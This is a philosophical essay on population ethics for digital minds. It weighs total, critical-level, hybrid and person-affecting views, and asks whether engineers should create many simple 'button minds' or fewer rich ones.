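Hare was writing about abortion. He concluded that there is a presumption against it, but that the interests of other people, or of a child who could be born later, can fairly easily outweigh that presumption. But his argument does not depend on pregnancy. The philosopher Michael Tooley had imagined a drug that makes a kitten embryo grow into a being with a human mind, and thought we would have no duty to give kittens the drug. Hare replied that if he discovered he had grown from such a kitten, he would be just as glad that nobody had aborted it. A digital mind that was glad to be alive could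 reason the same way about the engineer who made it.

An obvious objection is that Hare's rule would require us to have as many children as possible. He answered it by imagining that we could produce adults instantly by waving a wand, much like copying a digital mind. Even then, he argued, at some point each additional person would burden the others more than she gained. To find that point, we should imagine living everyone's life in turn, including the "nonlives" of those who are never born. This leads to the same policy as the total view. Under this policy, the engineer should create the mind, because a gain of 6 outweighs a burden of 2, and the gap is closed.

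Hare used the same test to choose between two possible children. Suppose a couple can have one child now or a different one later, but not both. If a pregnancy has an 80 per cent chance of producing a happy child, and ending it would give the next child only a 40 per cent chance of being born, someone who had to live both lives in turn would choose to continue the pregnancy. If the first child would be miserable, she would choose the second. Hare admitted he didn't know how widely to apply the test. A birth can make other births more or less likely, and he left open whether the alternatives should include only children from the same family. This difficulty would be serious for digital minds, since a computer that runs one mind could have run any of a vast number of others.

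The weakest step in the argument is the move from being glad to having a duty. Linda may be glad that a stranger left her a fortune without thinking that the stranger had to do it, or that she must now leave her own money to strangers. Her gladness is evidence that the gift was good for her. A person can also be glad to be alive and think it would have been all right if her parents had stayed childless. Hare's rule has force only for someone who, looking back, insists that her parents should have had her.

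### A veil of ignorance that includes possible people

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what kind of society people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in it. If the chooser could be any possible person, they might turn out to be someone who never exists.

Suppose there are N possible people and she has an equal chance of being any of them. In a world where n of them exist with an average wellbeing of w, and where never existing has a value of u, she can expect

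[n·w + (N − n)·u] / N = u + n(w − u) / N.

Let there be 1,000 possible people. She can choose a world with 10 people at a wellbeing of 8 or one with 100 people at 3:

| | 10 people at 8 | 100 people at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| She is certain to exist | 8 | 3 |
| She may not exist, and non-existence is worth 0 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| She may not exist, and non-existence is worth 5 | 5.03 | 4.80 |

If she is certain to exist, she chooses the highest average. If she might never exist and non-existence is worth 0, she chooses the highest total, because n·w / N is the total divided by a constant. If non-existence is worth 5, she ranks worlds exactly as a critical-level view with a critical level of 5 does. The veil therefore supports the total view only if we already assume that she might never exist and that never existing is worth the same as a life at 0. Under these assumptions, creating the digital mind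 raises her expectation by (6 − 2) / 1,000, and she would want the galaxies filled with flourishing beings.

Rawls rejected the idea of a gathering of all possible people, which he thought stretched fantasy too far. Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that although we can imagine a history in which we never existed, we can't suppose that we might actually turn out never to exist. Someone choosing behind the veil can pretend not to know whether she is rich or poor, but she already knows that she exists. Defenders can reply that the veil is only a device for being impartial and needn't describe a situation anyone could be in. But then the veil merely expresses a prior decision to be impartial between actual and possible people. Another problem is that if the number of possible people is infinite, the chance of being one of the finitely many who exist is zero, so every finite population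 looks equally good.

### A critical level

If the critical level is c, an outcome is worth

(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c).

With c at 5, the digital mind contributes 6 − 5 = 1. Existing people lose 2, so creating it is worth −1 and the engineer shouldn't do it. If they lost less than 1, she should. A civilisation with this standard would fill the galaxies only if it could give the new beings lives well above 5.

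People usually accept a critical level because of a puzzle that Parfit called the mere addition paradox. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, gives a version in which population A consists of ten billion people with excellent lives, at 100. Population A+ has the same people, equally well off, and many more with lives barely worth living, at 1. In Z, there are as many people as in A+, but all of them are at 2. It seems that adding lives worth living can't make A+ worse than A. Z seems better than A+, because it is equal and has a higher average. But then Z must be better than A, which many people can't accept. If there are a trillion extra people, the totals in billions are:

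| | A | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level of 0 (the total view) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,020 |
| Critical level of 5 | 950 | −3,050 | −3,030 |

With a critical level of 5, A is the best of the three, because adding a trillion modest lives counts as a harm. But critical levels have an unpleasant consequence, which Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 3, adding three people at 1 contributes 3 × (1 − 3) = −6, while adding one person whose life is worse than nothing, at −1, contributes −1 − 3 = −4, so it is better to add the person who suffers.

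Some philosophers replace the single level with a range. One outcome is then at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 5, A+ is better than A at level 0 and worse at level 5, so neither is better and they aren't equally good. The engineer's choice has the same result, since creating the mind is worth 4 at one end of the range and −1 at the other. This version implies that Z isn't worse than A, though not that Z is better, which is a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion. It also implies that adding enough people at 1 isn't better than adding someone who suffers.

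Broome thinks the range is arbitrary, and Nebel agrees. Adding a person with a good life, unlike choosing between law and medicine, involves only one value, and the larger population has more of it.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have a different objection. Suppose we add someone at level 3 and nobody else is affected. With a critical level of 5, the outcome is worse, but it isn't worse for the people who already existed or for the new person, who has a life worth living. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, any positive critical level is a mistake. A defender has to say that the outcome can be worse even though no one has anything to complain about, which is an odd claim for someone who holds a preference standard.

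### Strong reasons to help and weaker reasons to create

Chappell (2022), in *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives*, observes that paying for fertility treatment doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute for saving children from malaria, even if both result in one more happy child. He first considers whether the badness of death itself explains this, and it could explain some of the difference, since death thwarts people's plans. But if death were bad enough to explain all of it, a short and happy life would not be worth starting just because it ends, and he finds that hard to believe.

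His solution is to recognise two kinds of reason. We have reasons to help particular people for their own sake, and these apply to anyone who exists or will exist whatever we do. We also have impersonal reasons to want more good lives. Saving a child involves both kinds, while creating one involves only the impersonal kind. In the online discussion, a commenter suggested measuring the impersonal share with a number C between 0 and 1, so that the value of a choice is

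gains and losses to people who exist anyway + C × (wellbeing of new beings).

Chappell said that he would be most comfortable with C at around 0.5 but could easily be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8. In the engineer's case, creating the mind is worth 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 if C is 0.5, but 0.2 × 6 − 2 = −0.8 if C is 0.2. The exact weight can therefore determine whether creating one mind is worthwhile, but it hardly matters at the scale of a galaxy. If ten billion people could each give up 1 unit of wellbeing to create 10^15 minds at 6, the new lives would be worth 120,000 times the wellbeing given up, even with C at 0.2. On this view, a civilisation would have very strong reasons to close the gap, although individual couples would have only weak reasons to have children.

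The commenter thought that C should be close to 1. Suppose you create a baby in an artificial womb for a woman who wants a child, and you save another woman's newborn from a painless death. The outcomes are the same for the mothers and for the babies, so it is hard to see why saving the one baby would be much better than creating the other. Chappell agreed that the two acts are equally good in retrospect, once both babies exist, but thought that beforehand we have somewhat more reason to save than to create. On this view, a new being's interests gain weight once it exists. If running the mind made existing people worse off by 4, creating it would be worth 0.5 × 6 − 4 = −1 beforehand and 6 − 4 = 2 afterwards. The engineer should therefore not create it, but if she did, everyone would have reason to be glad.

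The hybrid view is also hard to reconcile with one of Parfit's cases, which Arrhenius discusses. There is enough money for only one of two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women to prevent a disability in 1,000 children who will be born in any case. The other would advise women to delay conception, so that 1,000 children without the disability are born instead of 1,000 different children with it. Parfit thought the programmes equally good. If C is 0.5, the second programme has only half the value of the first, and treating 501 children during pregnancy would be better than preventing 1,000 cases by delay. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, reports the contrary intuition that preventing 1,000 cases by delay seems better than preventing 999 by treatment.

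One can accept the first of these results and still think, as Chappell does, that it matters whether people survive or are replaced. Another commenter compared 100 people who live for 100 years with 100 people who live for 50 years and are then replaced by 100 others, equally happy, who live for the next 50. Total wellbeing is the same, and the commenter thought the two histories morally identical. Chappell asked him to imagine being there in year 49, choosing between letting everyone live on and letting them die so that strangers could take their place. It is very difficult to be indifferent between these options, but the total view, which sets C at 1, seems to require indifference.

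### Can existence be better for someone than never existing?

Hare's argument and the veil of ignorance both treat a possible person as someone who could lose by not existing. One objection is that a person who never exists has no preferences and can't be worse off. Davies complained that Hare gives interests to people who never exist and weighs those interests against each other. We can decide which child a couple should have by comparing two situations, each with one child, without supposing that the child who is never born has lost anything.

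Hare anticipated this. He thought it strange that an act could escape being wrong simply by preventing its victim from existing. He argued that if we poisoned the environment so badly that the next generation was half the size it would have been, we would have done badly by that generation, so it would be odd if we had done nothing bad to it by making everyone sterile. He concluded that someone who would have enjoyed life is harmed by not existing, although he doesn't suffer from it. Hare defended possible people's claims again in "Possible People" (1988), and the main practical thesis of *Essays on bioethics* (1993) is that we can harm them by keeping them from existing. The sterility example is a good reason to think that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show that the victims are the people who were never born.

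Broome argues, against Hare, that existing can't be better for Linda than never having existed. If it were, never existing would have been worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Linda for it to be worse for. As Arrhenius points out, the argument applies equally to miserable lives, so it can't support the asymmetry.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that if Linda had never existed, this would not have been worse for her. But they deny that it would have to be worse for her in order for existing to be better for her. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person, and it can hold only if the person exists. Since Linda exists, we can say that her life is better for her than never existing, and that never existing is worse for her than her life. In a world without her, neither comparison holds. We normally assume that if one outcome is better for someone,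 the other would be worse for her if it came about. They think we assume this only because we are used to comparing outcomes in which the person exists either way.

They still need to explain how her life can be better than a state in which she has no wellbeing at all. They propose imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Linda. The angel would prefer, for her sake, that she exist if her life would be good and that she not exist if it would be terrible. This works as a test, but as a definition it risks being circular, because preferring something "for her sake" may just mean preferring what is better for her.

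Melinda Roberts gives people who don't exist a wellbeing of zero, on the ground that someone with no properties has nothing to add up. This makes it easy to compare existing with never existing, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it contradictory, since having zero wellbeing would itself be a property. Holtug argues in *On the value of coming into existence* (2001) that existence can be better for someone than never existing, and that never coming into existence can, in an important sense, harm a person. McMahan agrees with Broome that existence can't be better for anyone, but thinks it can be good for them. Suppose we can create someone who will live happily to 80, create the same person with a happy life that ends at 60, or create nobody. On this view, either life would be good for the person, and the longer one would be better for them than the shorter, but neither would be better for them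 than not existing. McMahan argues that we have a moral reason to give people benefits of this kind.

It isn't clear how much this debate helps the engineer. On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's account, if she creates the mind, existing is better for it than not existing. If she doesn't, there is nobody for whom creating it would have been better. A reason to create it, available in advance, requires a further principle, such as that one outcome is better than another if it would be better for everyone who would exist in either of them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show how this principle can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose ten billion people at 100 are all raised to 101, and a trillion people are added at 1. This is better for the original people, and better for the new ones than not existing. Moving everyone to 2 would then make the population equal and raise the total from 2,010 billion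 to 2,020 billion. If that is a further improvement, we have reached the Repugnant Conclusion by steps that each seemed to benefit people or make them more equal. They say that one can treat this as an argument for accepting the conclusion or as a reason to doubt the principle.

*Against person affecting views* (2009) instead proposes that when we lament the absence of happy people, we lament a loss to the world, which exists, and not to people who don't. This avoids having to say who is harmed. But the world has no preferences, so someone who accepts this view is no longer judging outcomes by how well they satisfy anyone's preferences.

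### Idealised preferences

Some proposals for AI systems also have to specify whose preferences count. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would idealise only the preferences of existing humans. Animals, future people and digital minds would matter to the extent that these idealised humans cared about them, which might be a great deal. The idealised humans might even decide to give other beings a say. But if they didn't care, a happy digital mind's own preferences would give the AI no reason to create it.

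In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret (2023) argues that such an AI should directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and possible future digital minds. His main reason is that an AI guided only by human wishes might cause suffering on an astronomical scale. For a pig that is already alive, this means counting one more individual's interests. Digital minds are harder to count because the AI's own decisions could determine which of them ever exist. If it counts only those it ends up creating, its decision can justify itself, as under actualism. If it counts all those it could create, it needs some way to weigh a mind's existence against its non-existence, which again requires choosing a zero point.

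### What has to be added

Each extension relies on at least one premise that we couldn't learn by finding out what people now want. The values here are for the engineer's mind:

| Extension | Value of creating the mind | Added premise |
|---|---|---|
| Counting beings once they exist | −2 | A being's preferences get full weight when it starts to exist, whether or not anyone wants them to |
| Summing over everyone who ever lives | 4 | New satisfied preferences add value, and a life counts as good above a particular zero point |
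| Hare's Golden Rule | 4 | We should do for possible people what we are glad that others did for us |
| Veil with possible people | 4 | Never existing is an outcome one might draw, and it is worth 0 |
| Critical level of 5 | −1 | A new life adds value only if its wellbeing is above 5 |
| Chappell's hybrid, with C at 0.5 | 1 | Good lives matter impersonally, and new ones count half as much as existing ones |

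Hare's argument comes closest to relying only on preferences, because it starts from the fact that people are glad to be alive. But they are glad about their own lives, and Hare needs his extended version of the Golden Rule to turn that into a reason to create someone else.

Existing people might want society to count possible beings, but those beings' weight would still depend on existing people's wishes. Someone who thinks a happy digital mind would matter regardless of those wishes has to defend one of the premises in the table on its merits.

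The original standard has the same problem. Asking existing people what they want can't establish that only their preferences count. If they voted unanimously that nobody else matters, we would learn what they prefer, but we would still have to decide whether they were entitled to settle the question for everyone who might have lived.

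## What a standard that counts possible beings recommends when minds can be designed

If a civilisation accepts that new satisfied preferences add value, and counts them for everyone who ever lives, it has a reason to create new beings, but it also has to decide which ones. Parents can't choose what their child will want, but an engineer who builds digital minds may be able to. Her way to satisfy a lot of preferences using the fewest resources could be to build minds that want very little.

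### Ten rich minds or 100,000 simple ones

Say the engineer has 1,000 units of computing power. She can run ten minds with rich aims, at 100 units each. Each wants 500 things over its life, such as close friends and an understanding of black holes, and gets 450 of them. Or she can run 100,000 very simple minds at 0.01 units each. In an example taken from Shulman and Bostrom, each of these minds wants only that someone press a particular red button at least once. If the engineer presses it, all 100,000 have everything they want.

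If a satisfied preference counts 1 and a frustrated one −1, a rich mind has a wellbeing of 450 − 50 = 400 and a button mind has a wellbeing of 1. The rich mind has 400 times the wellbeing but costs 10,000 times as much, so a plain sum favours the button minds. Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Ten rich minds | 100,000 button minds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Every mind has an equal say | 9 | 100,000 |
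| Rich minds' preferences are 50 times as strong | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| A button mind counts one thousandth as much | 4,000 | 100 |
| Critical level of 5 | 3,950 | −400,000 |

Equal say scores how fully each mind's preferences are satisfied, from 0 if it gets nothing it wants to 1 if it gets everything. A rich mind then scores 0.9 and a button mind scores 1. Shulman and Bostrom object that methods like this can give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. Setting the weights by bargaining power would avoid that problem, but they think this approach comes close to "might makes right".

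Counting the strength of preferences favours the rich minds only until the engineer builds button minds whose desire to have their button pressed is 50 times as strong, which raises their total to 5 million. But it isn't clear what "50 times as strong" would mean, because a button mind has no other preferences to compare this one with. We could look at its emotions or complexity instead, but then we would no longer be measuring only how well it gets what it wants.

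Weighting minds by complexity works in the table because the weight falls steeply enough as minds get simpler. Suppose a mind of size k takes k units of resources to create and has a value of k^a. Then 1,000 units can make 1,000/k such minds, with a total value of 1,000 × k^(a−1). The best choice is the smallest minds that count at all if a is below 1, and one giant mind if a is above 1. Minds of roughly human size are best only if something special happens at that size, which Shulman and Bostrom find a little suspicious.

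A critical level rules out button minds with a single wish, but the engineer can instead build minds that each want 20 buttons pressed. If these cost twice as much, she gets 50,000 of them, each with a wellbeing of 20. With a critical level of 5, their total is 50,000 × (20 − 5) = 750,000. She therefore still looks for the cheapest design that is comfortably above the critical level.

### From Parfit's conclusion to an affordable option

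The plain sum's verdict resembles Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion about huge populations with lives barely worth living. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, shows how small steps lead to it. The example starts with a million people who each have a million units of pleasure. A population of two million with 999,999 units each seems better, since it has twice as many people and they are almost as happy. If we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we arrive at people with one unit each. Their number has over 300,000 digits, and their total pleasure is vastly greater than at the start.

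Sebo applies the same reasoning to different kinds of beings. If a population of ants would have more pleasure in total than a population of humans, then utilitarians who maximise total pleasure should prefer to create the ants, other things being equal. He thinks they should accept this in theory. Self-interest and our poor grasp of large numbers would make such a conclusion seem wrong even if it were right. In practice, we know little about how to give ants good lives, and humanity's survival may matter more for the far future.

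Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, give numbers for a similar case. There are about 10^19 insects. If each can feel even a millionth as much as a human, together they can feel as much as 10^13 humans, over a thousand times the number alive today. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether we should accept that insects take priority or reject the principle that implies it.

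Button minds differ from Parfit's huge population in two ways. They need few resources, so a civilisation could choose to create them, whereas the last population in Sebo's sequence could never fit in the reachable universe. They also have everything they want, while the people in Parfit's example have lives barely worth living. If we measure wellbeing by the share of someone's preferences that are satisfied, button minds are better off than any human. Even the average view, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, then favours them, because their average is 1 and the rich minds' is 0.9.

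### Satisfied, happy or flourishing

A button mind's perfect score seems absurd because we expect someone who has everything she wants to be happy and have a good life. In human lives, these usually go together. Forethought points out that the main accounts of wellbeing have similar practical implications today because most help consists of things like money, education and health, which are useful whichever account is right. The objective goods that people say they want, such as friendship, also tend to make their experiences better.

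A designer can separate satisfied preferences, happiness and objective goods. She could build a mind that wants a button pressed and feels nothing when someone presses it. She could build what Forethought calls happiness machines, which are in a state of bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Or she could build a brilliant scholar that has loyal friends but takes no pleasure in anything and always wants more than it has. Filling a galaxy with the unfeeling button minds would be very good if wellbeing consists of satisfied preferences, but no better than leaving it empty if wellbeing consists of happiness or objective goods.

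If a preference is just whatever best explains a system's goal-directed behaviour, software can have preferences without being conscious, but whether it could then have any welfare is controversial. Some of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought an artificial system could have welfare without experience, citing unconscious goals and preferences. Others thought welfare requires experience.

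*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, a 2025 study of how to measure AI welfare, uses preferences as its measure because many theories agree that satisfying them goes along with welfare. Its two experiments found robust correlations between models' stated preferences and their behavior. This is good evidence that a model has fairly stable preferences, but it can't show that satisfying them is good for the model. The link between satisfaction and welfare is also least reliable when a mind's makers can choose what it wants.

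A standard could count a preference only if the mind endorses having it, or only if it comes with feelings such as joy and stress. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could meet such conditions, and that virtual reality could supply close analogues of love, knowledge and achievement. The conditions would then rule out fewer designed minds, but the minds that met them would also be less objectionable. A mind that enjoys its friendships, endorses wanting them and learns from them is very different from a button mind, even if it is cheap to run.

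Some philosophers would still object to creating certain minds that are both happy and satisfied. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) considers AI persons who want nothing more than to serve humans and take the utmost pleasure in it. He compares creating them to creating a race of self-abnegating slaves. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

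Shulman and Bostrom observe that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, and that there may be no natural default. So the problem can't simply be that someone else chose what these minds want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which is about AI systems that shape what people want, offers a more useful test: whether someone has meaningful options, understands the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can revise her aims. A mind that could only ever want to serve would fail this test, however satisfied it was.

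### Replacing people who are hard to satisfy

New minds may need resources that existing people are using. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke notes that we can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. Changing the preference is sometimes reasonable. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents might encourage an interest in painting instead.

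But Zinke argues that if only the amount of satisfaction matters, we should all plug ourselves into a machine that deletes our unsatisfied preferences and makes us intensely want whatever is already true. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, we would want it to be even. People would object to having their preferences changed, but the machine could remove that objection first.

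Zinke mentions in a footnote that the machine could satisfy more preferences by creating new subjects. It would then be simpler to replace Lucia than to adjust her preferences. Suppose she uses 100 units of resources and, like the rich minds, has 450 preferences that will come true and 50 that won't. She also wants to go on living, with strength s. If she lives, the total is 400 + s. If the engineer painlessly kills her, all her preferences are frustrated, but her 100 units can run 10,000 button minds. The total is then 10,000 − 500 − s, which is higher if s is below 4,550.

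Lucia's objection has full weight in the sum, but it can still be outweighed. If button minds needed half the resources, s would have to be at least 9,550 to save her. A rule against killing would protect her, but it would have to come from outside the sum. It also wouldn't stop a civilisation from letting its human population dwindle and giving each dead person's resources to simpler minds.

Replacing someone is harder to defend than changing their preferences. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Chris Heathwood describes a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeal to you now, and a drug that will gradually make you want them. Heathwood believes this life would be better for you if it satisfied far more of the desires you would come to have, though he wouldn't choose it himself and doesn't think refusing it is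 irrational. You would at least be the one who enjoyed the new life, whereas Lucia gets nothing if button minds replace her.

### Beings who gain more than humans

Designed minds could also put humans at a disadvantage by having extremely good lives. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, who gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it, and argued that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to them. Shulman and Bostrom use the more neutral term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing.

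Besides being cheap and fast, such a being could feel better than we do. Hunger regulates our pleasure in food, and boredom dulls most other pleasures when we repeat them. A designer could leave out these limits and might also be able to produce pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave us stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much.

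*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate one being that gains more than any human with many beings that together outweigh humans. Preventing any being's wellbeing from counting for more than the happiest human's would protect us from a single giant mind claiming everything, but a billion digital minds with ordinary human wellbeing could still outweigh a million humans.

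Ordinary principles of fairness could have a similar result. Suppose a government divides 1 million units of income equally among 10,000 humans. Each gets 100 and needs 50 to survive. If there are also 990,000 digital minds that need 1 unit each, an equal share falls to 1 unit. That is enough to keep a digital mind alive but only a fiftieth of what a human needs. If everyone has a vote, the digital minds can outvote the humans 99 to 1. To prevent these outcomes, the government would have to treat humans better than digital minds or limit how many copies the minds can make of themselves.

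Humans could choose not to create such beings, and Shulman and Bostrom discuss an argument by Nicholas Agar that we have a moral reason not to. But if the standard counts possible beings, all the good lives that the new beings would have easily outweigh the threat to humans.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. This would be much less painful for humans than it sounds, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent would be 100 times everything humans own today. Keeping to this division would be harder than agreeing on it. Once super-beneficiaries exist, giving them the last 0.01 per cent would raise the sum of wellbeing a little further, and they may have the power to take it.

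Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority have good lives and want to uphold the arrangement. To judge whether the special rules would be fair, they ask what rules we would accept for humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably limit how many they could have, or require them to provide for each one. They also compare the protected human share to our support for minorities with expensive needs.

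Designing minds to agree is more troubling, since many people would object to genetically engineering children to be respectful. Shulman and Bostrom reply that an engineered child might have other inclinations that conflict with the implanted one, while a digital mind might not. That could prevent inner conflict, but built-in consent is still no evidence that the terms are fair. The compromise also doesn't determine what kind of minds should get the 99.99 per cent, and they could be button minds if we simply add up satisfied preferences.

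### Preferences about a whole life

Adding up satisfied preferences can give strange results even within a single life. Parfit imagines that someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you would always have plenty of the drug. The desire itself would be neither pleasant nor painful. Say each morning's desire has a strength of 10, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5,000. After 10,000 mornings, the sum is 100,000 − 5,000 = 95,000, so becoming an addict looks like a great benefit, though Parfit thought it would not benefit you at all.

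Parfit first considered ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire for it to stop, so this rule would imply that agony can't be bad for her. He then proposed counting only global preferences, which are about your whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. For example, you would prefer not to be an addict, and you formed that preference with the daily cravings in mind.

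On this rule, button minds that can't think about their lives as a whole add nothing, so the engineer should choose the rich minds. The rule also gives no weight to some lives that seem good, such as those of a contented animal or a person who happily takes each day as it comes. Because the rule is still entirely preference-based, the engineer could get around it by building minds that are just able to think about their lives as a whole and want only a life in which someone presses the button. Even if each needs 1 unit to run, she could run 1,000 of them and fully satisfy the one global preference each has.

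Heathwood doubts that the drug case works. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if you want it while you are having it, so if you still want the injection as you get it, the injection should be pleasant. The addiction would then be much like craving an apple every day and always having one.

Parfit also used global preferences against a version of the Repugnant Conclusion within one life. He would prefer 50 superb years to an endless life that is barely worth living, although the endless life would eventually contain more satisfied desires. Heathwood replies with a sequence of lives, each twice as long as the last and about 95 per cent as good per year. Each life seems better than the one before, and most people would prefer it. After 45 steps, a year is only a tenth as good as at the start, but the life lasts more than 10^15 years. Someone who prefers every step must either prefer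 this long, drab life to the first one or have circular preferences. Global preferences therefore block the conclusion only for people who reject at least one step.

### What a fully informed mind would want

A standard could count only what someone would want if she knew all relevant facts and reasoned well. This excludes preferences that rest on mistakes, such as a wish to drink from a glass that happens to contain poison, but it does little to exclude preferences that were designed into a mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) observes that if AIs can have actual desires, they can have idealised ones too. A mind designed to care only about a button might still want only the button after learning everything about physics, friendship and its own origins.

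Parfit takes an example from John Rawls of a man who could do important work in mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass, knowing exactly what he is giving up. If his informed preference determines what is best for him, then counting grass is best for him. Henry Sidgwick, who considered a similar theory in the nineteenth century, concluded that a person's good is what he would want if his desires were in harmony with reason.

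Sidgwick's condition could exclude both the grass counter and the button minds, but only because it assumes that some things are more worth wanting than others, so a standard that included it would no longer rely on preferences alone. The condition could also exclude good lives, since the grass counter may be a cheerful man with many friends, and people have often considered others' harmless passions unreasonable.

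### Priority for people who already exist

Zinke considers a principle that would keep us out of the preference machine by requiring us to satisfy people's actual preferences first and change those preferences only if they can't be satisfied. We could extend this to new minds by allowing the engineer to create only those that existing people accept. Lucia would then be safe from replacement as long as existing people objected to it, and they could also refuse to fill the galaxies with button minds.

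The existing population could refuse rich minds just as easily. If existing people didn't want any more digital minds, the standard would exclude billions of flourishing lives, and the original shortfall would return. If they found button minds charming, the standard would allow them. The limit could also weaken over time, because each new mind joins the existing population. An engineer who wanted more button minds could first create many minds that approve of them.

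This limit is based only on preferences, but Zinke doubts that preferences alone can justify giving priority to existing ones. If satisfaction is all that matters, it shouldn't matter who wanted something first. The natural justification is that people should direct their own lives, which is a claim about autonomy. A narrower limit would protect existing people's lives and reserve a fixed share of resources for them, leaving the rest for new beings. It would exclude fewer good lives, but the engineer would still need another rule to choose between rich minds and button minds.

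A threshold tied to the wellbeing of people already alive, like the one Pérez-Nievas proposed for children, would help with that choice. If the worst-off living person has a wellbeing of 300, the engineer shouldn't create button minds at 1, but she may create rich minds at 400. This works only if we measure wellbeing by the amount of satisfaction, because button minds would rank above everyone if we measured it by the share of preferences satisfied.

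The threshold also excludes more good lives as society improves. In a utopia where nobody is below 1,000, it would exclude the rich minds at 400, although their lives would be just as good as before. Super-beneficiaries would always be above it, so it would not protect humans from their claims. The wellbeing it measures may consist entirely of satisfied preferences, but excluding decent lives because others are better off is a judgement about fairness.

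Parfit ends his essay with a view that would exclude button minds more directly. Perhaps what is good for someone is to have things like knowledge, love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. A pressed button would then be worth nothing, however much a mind wanted it, and a scholar who didn't care about knowledge would gain little or nothing from having it. This view gives preferences an essential role but also requires a list of things worth wanting, so it is only partly preference-based. Depending on the list, it could also exclude people who are happy with simple pleasures. It wouldn't settle how many minds to create. The engineer would still have to decide whether 1,000 minds that each had one friend and a little knowledge were better than ten with much fuller lives.
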